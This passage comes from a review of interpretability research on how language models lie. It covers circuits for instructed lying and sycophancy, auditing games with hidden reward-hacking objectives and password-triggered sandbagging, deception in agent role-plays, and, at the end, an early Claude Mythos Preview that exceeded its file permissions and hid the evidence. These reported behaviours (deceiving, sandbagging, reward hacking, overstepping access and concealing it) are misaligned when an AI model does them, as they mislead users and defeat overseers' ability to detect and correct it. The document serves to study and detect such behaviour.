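The language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning. They explain that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies that somebody can already detect in some way. They conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability", but may still help as one tool among several.

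In an *auditing game*, one group plants a secret in a model and a different group looks for it. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model exploits flaws in the reward models that score replies during training, and conceals that it does so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the objective in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and have released a copy of the model for others to study. The success of the team with an SAE, which Nanda cited, is good evidence that SAE features can give investigators useful leads. But the teams had to find what the model was hiding, not the parts that hide it, and an SAE could help them find the objective even if it contained no feature for concealment.

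The AI Security Institute ran its own game, in which some models were secretly sandbagging. Linear probes and SAEs also helped in this game, but they were fragile and missed some of the sandbagging models. These models underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which is probably closer to a reflex than to a decision to mislead.

### Other routes

Even if the car seller's heads passed every other test, the model might have a backup route to the same lie, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers can look for such routes by removing the heads and then trying hard to make the model lie anyway, using new prompts, new motives and searches over the remaining components. If they fail, that is evidence that the heads are the only route, but its strength depends on how thoroughly they searched and how much they wanted to succeed.

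Cooney and colleagues suggest testing detectors by having an opposing team train models to lie without being caught. They didn't do this themselves but consider it an important next step. For a circuit, the team would try to produce lies while leaving the heads' activity unchanged. Researchers could then make a limited claim, such as that a particular team, with a month and full access to the weights, found no way to make this model lie about a car after the heads were removed.

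## What circuits have been found in models that are told to lie?

Most proposed circuits for lying come from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to lie, which is the easiest way to get it to do so. The instruction lets researchers know which answers to count as lies. They can use true-or-false questions to keep each answer to one token, and change a sentence of the prompt to get an honest run for comparison.

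### Forty-six heads in Llama-2-70B

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) traced instructed lying to 46 of the 5,120 attention heads in Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat. They used a system prompt to tell the model either to be honest or to lie, then asked it whether simple statements were true or false. They kept only statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly with high confidence.

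At first, the model tended to answer "False" when told to lie, whatever the statement. Campbell and colleagues mostly fixed this by writing the start of its answer, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With the best prompts, the model was over 95% accurate when told to be honest and often under 5% accurate when told to lie. Random guessing would score about 50%, so to score close to zero, a model has to work out the correct answer and then give the opposite one.

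A linear probe was trained on each attention head's output to tell true statements from false ones in honest runs, then tested on lying runs. Before about layer 23 of 80, some probes were still around 90% accurate. After that layer, the accuracy of many probes fell, in some cases to 10%. The probes at 10% usually labeled true statements as false and false statements as true.

Activation patching identified the same part of the model. Copying the outputs of all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. The researchers then repeated the patching on 50 statements, leaving out one head at a time. Accuracy fell when any one of 46 heads was left out. Patching only those 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts, better than patching all 320, perhaps because some of the others make the correct answer less likely. With 50 statements,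 one changed answer moves accuracy by two points, so some of the 46 may have been selected because of a single statement.

The same 46 heads also worked on new topics and new wordings of the instruction, though not equally well. These are average accuracies over six topics, with the same question and the same opening to the answer:

| What the system prompt says | Lying | Lying, with 46 heads patched |
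|---|---|---|
| You are a deceitful AI that always gives the wrong answer (used to choose the heads) | 9% | 62% |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 15% | 76% |
| Answer in a lying manner | 7% | 70% |
| Manipulate your user with incorrect answers | 5% | 55% |
| Answer in an inaccurate manner | 10% | 40% |

The honest prompt averaged 86% accuracy. With a different opening to the answer, patching the "lying manner" runs gave 95%, almost the same as the honest model's 96%. A model can't reach 95% on a mix of true and false statements by mostly giving the same answer, so the patching restores correct answers, whereas the feature ablation by Tiwari and colleagues mainly made Gemma answer "False" more often. Patching in the other direction was less reliable: copying the heads' outputs from lying runs into honest ones cut accuracy on scientific facts from 96% to 20% with the original prompts, but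 only to 71% with the "deceptive manner" prompt.

Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal they saw could come from heads carrying a signal for truth, a signal for intent, or something more general, such as the choice of answer token. The patched activations came from an honest run on the same statement, so they may just have transferred the right answer. Researchers could test this by copying activations from an honest run on a statement with the opposite truth value. The model should then correctly judge the statement it was given if the heads carry an intention to be honest, but misjudge it if they carry the answer. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which studies how models commit to a deception while reasoning, includes a related control that uses activations from unrelated examples.

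The heads also work indirectly. Attention layers before layer 40 add almost nothing directly to the logits for "True" and "False", and most of the direct contribution comes from layers 45 to 75. Ranking heads by direct logit attribution would therefore have missed all 46.

### Where the lie forms

Zeroing an attention head can't import the true answer, because it copies nothing from an honest run. If the model then tells the truth, that answer must have come from elsewhere in the lying run. Huan and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B.

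Before the reply begins, candidate lies appear at the marker tokens that separate turns in a chat. Huan and colleagues found them with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final conversion to logits at intermediate layers to show which words score highest there. When the model had to lie about the capital of Australia, the top-scoring word in late layers was "Canberra" at the question mark, but wrong answers ranked first at the marker tokens. The model then answered "Melbourne".

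The model also rehearses true answers before giving them, so rehearsal alone isn't evidence of a mechanism specific to lying. The evidence for one comes from zeroing the MLPs at the marker tokens, five layers at a time. When the zeroed layers were among the first 15, the model became much worse at lying and often told the truth. The same intervention had little effect when the model was prompted to tell the truth. The token that produces the first word of the lie reads from the marker tokens at around layer 13.

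Huan and colleagues then searched for individual attention heads involved in lying. They removed the head whose removal reduced lying most, then repeated the search on the remaining heads. This partly guards against backup heads, because a head that takes over from a removed one can be found in the next round. Zeroing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of ordinary errors. The result covers only clear-cut cases, since the model rarely got the test questions wrong when honest and almost always lied about them when told to.

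The effect also appeared in at least some longer replies. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, the model called him a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 attention heads zeroed, it called him the founder of Amazon. Zeroing parts of Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results at somewhat later layers, and again only a few heads were important.

It is harder to say how the intervention affects the model's other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that steering the model raised its honesty rate from 20% to 60% and lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61.3% to 59.7%, but this doesn't show what removing 12 heads does. Those heads may also be the ones that process the instruction to lie. Without them, the model would then answer honestly by default, just as a model that couldn't process "answer in French" would answer in English. A good control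 would check whether the model can still follow harmless instructions that change its answers after the heads are removed.

Other models seem to follow the same broad pattern. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* induced 20 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to lie, and described three stages in how their activations develop. Patching again identified a small set of layers and heads, all in the third stage. Steering reduced lying effectively only when applied to the layers of that stage.

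### When the effect spreads out

Golechha and Dao got a different result by starting from a direction. They computed a dishonesty direction from instruction pairs in Mistral-7B and added it to the residual stream at layer 15, at every token. This made the model's replies dishonest on all 20 test requests. For example, when a user asked whether to admit taking credit for a colleague's work, steering changed the model's answer from yes to no. Most of these replies are advice to conceal something, so they are weak evidence that the model was asserting things it represented as false.

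They ruled out two simple explanations. The direction doesn't just promote dishonest-sounding words. When they converted it to token probabilities, the top two words, "fake" and "secret", each got under 1%, and many of the others seemed arbitrary. Nor does it work only by changing the first word to "No", with the rest of the reply following from that, because the direction was also needed at later tokens.

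Golechha and Dao then patched components from the steered run into the unsteered one and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards the steered ones. Many heads each contributed only a little. Patching two layers together had a much larger effect than patching either alone, especially when one of them was layer 16. They conclude that the direction doesn't act through a sparse circuit, which makes patching less useful.

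This result may differ from the short lists of heads found in the Llama models because the experiments looked at different parts of the process. Steering at layer 15 cannot affect earlier layers, so a search for what the steering changed can't find components there. In Huan and colleagues' Llama, which has 32 layers like Mistral-7B, the critical steps happened at about layers 10 to 15. If Mistral is similar, the injected direction bypassed those steps, and a few heads could write the signal that many others respond to. The experiments also measured success differently, and open-ended advice can change in many more ways than a one-word answer.

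### How the truth direction reverses

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) tracked layer by layer the reversal that Campbell and colleagues had noticed. Working mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, they took the difference of means between true and false statements separately for honest and lying runs, which gave two directions at each layer. They measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point opposite ways. They used 156 wordings of the instruction and kept only the runs in which the model obeyed.

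The two directions are nearly parallel at first. They begin to separate around layer 9, become perpendicular, and end up almost opposite, a change Yang and colleagues call a rotation. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) examines the same kind of reversal in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and also includes neutral prompts for comparison.

The directions could appear to rotate without any component turning the truth into its opposite. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *a* be +1 if the model is going to answer "True" and −1 if it is going to answer "False". Suppose the activation is

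h = b + tp + au

with *p* and *u* at right angles. An honest model has a = t, so its true and false statements differ along p + u. A lying model has a = −t, so they differ along p − u. The cosine similarity between those two directions is

(‖p‖² − ‖u‖²) / (‖p‖² + ‖u‖²)

Before the model starts preparing its answer, *u* is zero and the similarity is 1. The similarity falls to 0 when *u* is as long as *p*, and to −0.8 when *u* is three times as long. The direction would seem to turn as the answer signal grew, even though the representation of the truth along *p* stayed the same. A search for the component that reverses the truth would fail, because this model doesn't have one.

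The same reversal occurred when Yang and colleagues told models to agree with a user's wrong opinion. It also occurred when the model had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint, a task that involves no lying. It did not occur when the model was simply wrong about a fact. The reversal therefore seems to be a general sign that a model is working out one answer and giving another.

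To find the attention heads responsible, Yang and colleagues replaced heads' outputs in honest runs with average outputs from lying runs. Replacing a handful of heads in the middle layers produced most of the effect on the answer and also rotated the truth direction. Replacing the same number of random heads did almost nothing. An average over many statements shouldn't carry the answer to any one of them, so this result is better evidence that the heads carry the instruction to lie than a result from patching in outputs from a lying run on the same statement. But averaging could also weaken the model's signal for truth. The researchers say that the rotation and the lie seem to have a common cause, but that they haven't shown that the rotation produces the lie.

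The study's most useful comparison for finding an honesty circuit involves failed lies, in which the model was told to lie but told the truth. Failed lies looked like successful lies along a direction that separated honest runs from lying ones, but like honest answers along another direction that separated successful lies from failed ones. The first direction therefore mainly tracks the instruction to lie, although a researcher who had discarded the failed lies might easily have called it a direction for lying.

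*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same separation by training probes to detect a deceptive instruction, then testing whether they also identify the runs in which the model obeyed it. On new episodes and wordings, the probes scored between 0.365 and 0.705, where chance is 0.5.

A classifier that used each run's path along three directions through all the layers did better. It distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed lies with 90% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 77% on new system prompts. Yang and colleagues also tested it on role-plays in which the model had a motive to mislead but wasn't told to. It was 68% accurate on these, compared with 82% for a classifier trained on them.

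### Heads shared between sycophancy and lying

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that when a model agrees with a user who is wrong, it has detected the error rather than missed it. The argument, based on twelve models from five companies with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, is that the heads that respond to a user's mistake are largely the same ones that respond to any false statement.

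Pandey compared pairs of prompts for four tasks:

| Task | What differs between the two prompts |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Whether the user's proposed answer is wrong or right |
| "Factual lying" | Whether the statement the model has to judge is false or true |
| Instructed lying | Whether the prompt tells the model to lie or to be truthful |
| Opinion | Whether the model agrees or disagrees with a claim that has no right answer |

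Pandey uses "lying" for any linear signal that separates true assertions from false ones. In the "factual lying" task, the model judges a statement and doesn't have to lie. Similarly, the sycophancy comparison depends on whether the user is wrong, not on whether the model agrees. The main comparison is therefore between two situations in which a model might detect a false claim.

For each task, Pandey ranked every head by how much its output changed between the two prompts, and kept the top √N or so of a model's N heads. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so this gave 15 for each task. Two random sets of 15 would share about one head, but the sycophancy and factual sets shared 13. Across the twelve models, the two sets shared between 40% and 87% of their heads, with a median of 67%.

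The overlap between sycophancy and instructed lying is less impressive. The two shared 25 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B, but 10 of 40 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and 6 of 15 in Gemma-2-2B. When Pandey compared Gemma's sycophancy heads with those for a task that involved no judgement of correctness, 5 of 15 overlapped, almost as many as for instructed lying. In Gemma, the shared heads alone therefore give little reason to connect sycophancy with instructed lying.

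Path patching gave better evidence because it measured how much each head affected other heads and the output, rather than changes in activation. These effects were very similar across all three tasks, with correlations above 0.97 in Gemma-2-2B and at least 0.988 in Phi-4, although a few strong connections can dominate a correlation like this. In Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey had the resources to measure only the heads' direct effects on the output.

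The shared heads probably don't compute whether the user is right. In Gemma, the most important ones attended to much the same tokens whether the user was right or wrong, so the information about the error was already at those tokens. A full account of the circuit would have to trace that information back to where it was computed.

### Silencing the shared heads

When Pandey set the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model agreed with wrong users 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy at judging statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Zeroing random heads with equally large output weights shifted the logits by 0.61, compared with 3.91 for the shared heads. Pandey concludes that the circuit controls deference rather than knowledge.

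A simpler explanation is that these heads make the model less likely to say "yes". The sycophancy prompts end with "Am I correct?", while the factual prompts ask for "True" or "False". In Gemma, one end of the heads' shared direction promotes words such as "none" and "nothing", and the other promotes "yes" and "agreed". If removing the heads just makes "yes" more likely, the model will agree with more wrong users but still judge statements as "True" or "False" equally well. It should also agree more often with users who are right, unless it already always does.

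Zeroing the shared heads lowered factual accuracy only slightly in Qwen2.5-32B, from 68.5% to 67.5%. Accuracy stayed at 50% in Qwen3-8B, but guessing would also give 50% on an even mix of true and false statements, so this result isn't evidence that the model kept its knowledge. Before the intervention, Qwen3-8B always agreed with users who were wrong. Zeroing its shared heads lowered that rate by 61 percentage points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma.

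Even in Gemma, the shared heads' effect depends heavily on the rest of the model, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues found for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. With every attention head ablated, restoring just two of the shared heads returned sycophancy to its usual rate. But removing all 13 shared heads from the otherwise intact model increased sycophancy.

The shared heads did not prove necessary in models with 70 billion parameters. Replacing their outputs with averages in Llama-3.1-70B raised sycophancy by 3.5 percentage points, which Pandey couldn't distinguish from the effect of replacing random heads' outputs. In the newer Llama-3.3-70B, the rise was 3 points. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, since other parts of a large model can do the same job. That is plausible, but it means that a list of about 50 heads doesn't contain the whole mechanism. Putting activations into the shared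 heads recovered about 13% of the difference between runs in both models, far more than random heads did.

The evidence that models detect an error and then override that detection is also weaker in larger models. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference between trials in which the model gave in and trials in which it did not peaks in the middle layers, at more than twice its final value. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is greatest at the last layer, with no visible override in earlier layers.

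When a model agrees with an opinion, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads change their output, but they write along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. The cosine similarity between these two directions was below 0.14 in every model tested, whereas the average between sycophancy and factual errors was 0.43 to 0.81. Zeroing the heads had small effects on opinions, and the sign of the effect differed between models. The same heads can therefore carry unrelated signals, so listing them is not enough to describe an honesty circuit.

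### Why removing heads can have opposite effects

Removing attention heads from a Llama model stopped it from lying, and removing heads from Gemma made it agree with more falsehoods, but the experiments tested for different things. Campbell and colleagues kept the statement the same and changed the instruction, while Huan and colleagues chose heads whose removal stopped the model from following an instruction to lie. Both methods find components that read the instruction or act on it. Pandey's main comparison keeps the instruction the same and changes whether a claim is wrong, so it finds components that respond to errors.

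Suppose a user makes a false claim. A truth signal marking the claim as false pushes the model towards "no" with strength 3, and a tendency to please the user pushes it towards "yes" with strength 2, so the model answers "no". If researchers remove the truth signal, the model answers "yes", even though its tendency to please the user is unchanged. When the model is told to lie, the truth signal is still present, but the instruction outweighs it or reverses its effect. If researchers remove the instruction's influence, the truth signal determines the answer.

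On this account, removing the lying circuit and removing the honesty circuit are different operations, and researchers need to know which one they are performing before they edit a model. The account doesn't explain why removing the heads reduced agreement in Qwen3-8B. Pandey suggests that the direction of the effect depends on the model's original behavior, but this only describes the difference between models and doesn't predict the direction for a new one.

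### The shared heads after retraining

The shared heads remain after training that makes a model less sycophantic. Meta retrained Llama-3.1-70B to produce Llama-3.3-70B, and the rate of agreement with wrong users fell from 39% to 3.5%. The number of heads shared between sycophancy and factual errors fell only slightly, from 57 to 51 of 72. Removing what Pandey calls the sycophancy direction increased agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the old model and 27 in the new one.

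Pandey takes this as evidence that training masks the circuit without removing it. But the new model also had more room to get worse. With the direction removed, it agreed about 30% of the time, compared with about 50% for the old model, so the retraining must have changed more than removing this direction can undo.

Pandey also trained two smaller models with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour one of two replies. The preferred replies corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right, while a control used random preferences. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey then tested how well probes trained on the sycophancy prompts could still recognise false statements. Their AUROC changed by at most 0.026, within a margin of 0.05 set beforehand. Sycophancy was 3.6 times as common in Zephyr-7B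 as in Mistral-7B, the model it was retrained from, but the heads were much the same.

If these heads carry the information that a claim is wrong, it is unsurprising that they survive training to correct users, since a model needs that information to make corrections. The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor this signal, but they don't show that a hidden tendency to agree has also survived.

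### A circuit for keeping a secret

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* builds attribution graphs from features instead of heads. The system prompt gives Qwen3-4B a random word with an instruction to keep it hidden, and a user then asks for the word. The paper counts withholding the word as deceptive and revealing it as non-deceptive. But a model that says "I can't tell you" is keeping a secret without lying, so the resulting circuit may have little to do with false assertions.

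The researchers started from words in the prompt such as "hidden" and "confidential", followed the graph's connections towards the output, and noted features with labels related to secrecy or negation. They kept a feature if steering it flipped an answer. This produced a list of 112 features, but some are repeated, including one in layer 8 that appears three times under slightly different labels.

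They then steered the ten most common features together:

| Steering | Withheld answers that became disclosures | Disclosures that became withheld answers |
|---|---|---|
| Against the features | 100% | 0% |
| Towards the features | 50% | 21% |

Strengthening the supposed deception features (second row) turned half of the withheld answers into disclosures, and this happened more often than the intended effect. This casts doubt on the seemingly perfect result of steering against the features, since perhaps any large disturbance makes the model stop withholding the secret. The disturbance was very large, because the researchers added or subtracted five times each feature's strength *x*. Steering against a feature therefore set it to x − 5x = −4x, a negative value that the feature never takes on its own.

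The controls can't rule out this explanation because they were other features from the same list, and every feature on that list had already flipped at least one answer. The comparison can show that the ten common features have stronger effects than other features selected the same way, but not that they have stronger effects than arbitrary features.

Two features in the graph, labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", stood out because each fed into six of the ten features. Steering against this pair alone turned every withheld answer into a disclosure, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight features. The paper reports p < 0.001, but with only 28 control pairs, a given pair would rank first by chance about 3% of the time (1 in 29). The finding is still the best argument for using a graph here, since the pair that stood out by its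 connections also had the most effect.

### How far the evidence goes

The studies pass different tests:

| Study | Does changing the parts change the answer? | Does knowledge survive? | Are the parts needed? | Does it hold for other lies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Yes, usually in both directions | Yes, on easy statements | Untested by removal | New topics and wordings |
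| Golechha and Dao | Yes, by steering | Untested | No small set found | Untested |
| Huan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on easy questions | Yes, on selected questions | Some longer replies |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, unlike random heads | Untested | Untested by removal | The rotation also occurs in role-plays |
| Pandey | Yes, but not always the same way | Yes, in two models | Yes in Mistral-7B, no at 70B | Partly, across three tasks |
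| *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* | Yes, but often the wrong way | Untested | Only for keeping secrets | Untested |

None of them shows that the model has no other route to a lie.

The studies agree that Llama models told to lie still represent the truth in a readable form in their early and middle layers, then diverge from it well before the final layers. The crucial steps occur about 24 to 29% of the way through Llama-2-70B and 31 to 47% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B. When the answer is a single token, a small number of attention heads can change it. These findings make the middle layers a reasonable place to look for circuits, although they come mostly from one family of models.

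### Does following an instruction to lie count as dishonesty?

In Huan and colleagues' prompts, the same person asks for a lie and receives it. Someone who writes "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" won't come to believe that the capital is Melbourne. The model gives an answer that it represents as false, but it is hardly asserting that answer. Campbell and colleagues' set-up is closer to deception, because the order to lie is in the system prompt and the user who asks the question may not know about it.

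Glover warns in *Caught and Corrected* that a direction found from instructed lies may encode compliance with the word "lie". As an extreme example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* inserts replies that give no answer, so they can't be true or false. Probes still detected the deceptive instruction almost perfectly, with scores of 0.989 to 1.000, though these fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 on new episodes and wordings.

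Some evidence suggests that a model told to lie does more than swap labels. One of Campbell and colleagues' prompts told Llama-2-70B to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies. The model still gave mostly correct answers. It did obey a prompt that asked for inaccurate answers, but the 46 heads were less effective with that prompt than with prompts that mentioned lying or deception. The heads may therefore respond to the idea of deceiving someone, or just to words associated with it.

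Instructed falsehoods may also have little in common with instructed omissions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests steering with directions taken from instructed deception. Subtracting such a direction reduced instructed fabrication from 91% to 19%, but reduced omission only from 80% to 58%. A circuit for saying that worn brakes are fine might play a much smaller part when the seller doesn't mention the brakes.

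An instruction also replaces the model's own choice about whether to mislead. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares agents given only an incentive to deceive with agents given an explicit instruction, a deceptive role and worked examples. At one level of trust between the agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived 9% of the time with the incentive alone and 88% with the instruction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 53% to 86%. The two models deceive about equally often when told to, so a circuit for instructed lying would not explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro deceives so much more often without an instruction.

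## What has been seen inside models that mislead without being told to?

The worst case for developers is a model that starts misleading people without being told to, because nobody would know when to check. It is also the hardest to study, because researchers have no instruction to deceive that they could change for comparison, and few examples, since recent models rarely deceive people in ordinary use.

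Some researchers build situations in which a model would benefit from deception, then run it until it deceives. Others wait for a model to misbehave in training or everyday work, then analyze a single transcript in detail.

### The sentence where a model commits

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava place a model in five situations where it knows something the other party doesn't: playing a bluffing card game, guiding an explorer through a maze, recommending investments on commission, selling a used car with hidden defects, and negotiating a salary. The rules of each situation determine whether an action counts as deceptive, so nobody has to judge the model's intent. None of the prompts instruct the model to deceive, but some come close. The maze guide's stated goal is to keep the explorer in the maze longer, and the car seller has to choose between actions named "disclose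 issue" and "conceal issue".

They tested four models that reason in writing before they act. Because these models choose their words partly at random, the same prompt sometimes leads to an honest action and sometimes to a deceptive one. To find where the two paths part, the researchers keep the first *k* sentences of the model's reasoning, let it continue 50 times, and count how often it ends up deceiving:

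p(k) = deceptive continuations / all continuations

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

Suppose 10 of 50 continuations are deceptive after the eleventh sentence and 35 of 50 after the twelfth. Then *p* jumps from 0.2 to 0.7, so the twelfth sentence matters a great deal, whatever its content. The researchers call any jump above 0.3 a deceptive commitment. This threshold is about three standard errors, so chance alone would seldom produce such a jump at any given sentence.

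Human readers could usually see the change too. A majority predicted deception in 26% of cases when they read the reasoning up to just before the commitment, and in 79% when they read one more sentence.

But many deceptive runs contain no such sentence. One appeared in 58% of deceptive runs for the smallest Qwen model, 41% for a Llama model, 26% for a larger Qwen model and 16% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In the other runs, the model presumably leaned towards deception from the start or drifted into it. A circuit for commitment would therefore explain only some of the deception, and the smallest share of it in GPT-OSS-20B.

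The researchers also trained classifiers to spot commitments in four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that saw only the words performed close to chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.54. Those that used the model's attention patterns reached 0.64 to 0.73, and adding activations raised this to between 0.70 and 0.76. The most useful measurements were of how far attention at the end of a sentence departed from its earlier values. When making a commitment, the model tends to attend more to what it has just written.

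These scores are too low for a reliable monitor, and the signal may not be specific to deception. Similar classifiers did about as well at spotting the sentences where a model commits to being honest, so the classifiers could largely be detecting that the model is reaching any decision. The activations also came from the last layer, so these results don't show whether the middle layers carry a better signal.

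### Patching the commitment

To look for the parts of the model responsible for deception, Merrill and Srivastava took its reasoning up to where it committed to deceiving, then compared the deceptive sentence that followed with an honest continuation from the same point. They ranked attention heads by attribution patching, using only the card game, and kept the smallest set they tried that at least halved the deceptive sentence's average probability per token. They then copied activations from honest continuations into the same heads in the other situations.

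Four controls tested other explanations. Two patched random heads, one choosing them from anywhere in the model and the other from the same layers as the original heads. A third patched the original heads with averaged activations from unrelated deceptive sentences. The last added a direction pointing from honest towards deceptive activations, which shouldn't make a deceptive sentence less likely. The table gives the average fall in token probability outside the card game.

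| Model | Heads chosen | Honest activations | Random heads | Random heads, same layers | Unrelated deceptive activations | Deceptive direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 32 of 784 | 53% | 13% | 13% | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen 14B | 64 of 1,920 | 48% | 11% | 10% | 21% | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 8 of 1,024 | 31% | 3% | 5% | 21% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 77% | 29% | 31% | 69% | 51% |

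The results for the two Qwen models are good evidence that both the chosen heads and the source of the activations matter. Heads chosen on card-game bluffs also work on car sales and salary negotiations, which is impressive. The results for GPT-OSS-20B are much less convincing. Copying in deceptive activations had almost as much effect as copying in honest ones, and even pushing towards deception halved the probability of the deceptive sentence. The chosen heads in that model may simply be necessary for writing the sentence at all.

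Measuring the probability of one exact sentence also fails to distinguish a change in wording from a change in the decision to deceive. The honest continuation uses different words, so substituting its activations would make the original sentence less likely even if the heads carried only information about wording. Halving the probability of each of 20 tokens makes a sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still express the same deceptive plan in another sentence. Activations from a different deceptive continuation of the same reasoning would have been a better control, because they would change the words while keeping the decision.

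Steering is a better test because it measures what the model goes on to do. The researchers averaged the difference between honest and deceptive activations at the 32 heads in the smaller Qwen model, and added it while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. Deception fell from 63% to 52%. They kept the intervention brief and regard the drop as a lower bound on the effect, because the model can start deceiving again later. So far, the effect on behaviour is much smaller than the patching results might suggest.

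### A calculation worked backwards

Attribution graphs need only one prompt, so they can be used when there is no matching honest answer to compare with a misleading one. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In one example, the model has to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate this cosine directly. The user says they worked out the problem by hand and got 4.

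Claude writes out what looks like a calculation, giving 0.8 for the cosine and 4 for the answer. The graph shows that Claude worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would lead to it. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 feed into a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promotes "0.8".

Inhibiting these features moved the model away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed a real calculation, and Claude reached the right answer whatever the user suggested. The graphs therefore distinguished between two written explanations that could look equally sound to a reader.

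It is less clear that Claude was lying. Its reply misrepresents how it got the number, but the graph shows no sign that Claude represented the reply as false. Claude may have no record of its method to compare with what it writes. In a third example, with no suggested answer, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no calculation, only what looked like a guess. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. A circuit that compares beliefs with assertions might miss both cases.

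The graph also leaves out the most interesting step, why Claude attended to the user's answer at all. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for sycophancy or for using hints may be involved, but their method doesn't trace what causes attention. It would be worth testing whether the sycophancy heads that Pandey studied play a role.

### Why a familiar name can produce a false answer

Another of their circuits helps determine whether the model says it doesn't know. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it can't find such a person. Features for "can't answer" produce this reply, and the chat format turns them on, so not answering is the default. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the default, and Claude replies "Basketball".

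When Lindsey and colleagues amplified the known-answer features on the Batkin question, Claude named a sport, apparently at random. They found that the same kind of error also occurs without intervention. When a user asks for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude names a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features are weakly active, probably because Claude recognises his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

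This comes closer than most findings to a circuit for honesty in the everyday sense, since it affects whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. But it responds to familiarity, and a model can recognize a name without knowing the answer. The Karpathy reply is a confident guess, not a lie. A model that hides what it knows might do so by activating the same "can't answer" features, so they would be sensible to examine when studying the lies about knowledge in Liars' Bench.

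The circuit is also incomplete. Turning on the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make Claude refuse the Jordan question, and the other interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, so their graphs show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

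### A goal that is always active

Lindsey and colleagues also examined the model that Sam Marks's teams had audited, which secretly exploits flaws in reward models. Its training documents describe the supposed flaws, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, but further training taught it to exploit only some of them.

One feature represented the idea of these flaws. It was active in all 100 short chats tested, whatever the subject, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers removed the chat format. The goal seems to have become part of the assistant character. When the model added an unrequested verse about the poem it had just written, the graph traced the verse to this feature and several related ones. Suppressing these features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The model had no direct training in writing these verses, so this is good evidence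 that a general goal produced them.

The model also suggested chocolate as the best ingredient for a soup, but mostly through a direct route from cooking features to "chocolate" that bypassed its secret goal. This suggestion came mainly from habit, whereas the previous behaviour came mainly from pursuing the goal, although the model had the same goal in both cases. These graphs show how the goal affects what the model writes, but not how the model keeps it secret, which a search for honesty circuits would need to explain.

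### Concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes misbehaviour that arose during training and everyday work inside the company. The researchers used an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model and a *verbalizer*, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. All the examples come from early versions of Mythos Preview.

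In one case, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It hid code in a configuration file so that the code would run with greater privileges, and designed the code to delete itself afterwards. In a comment, the model said the deletion would keep later file comparisons tidy. But features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

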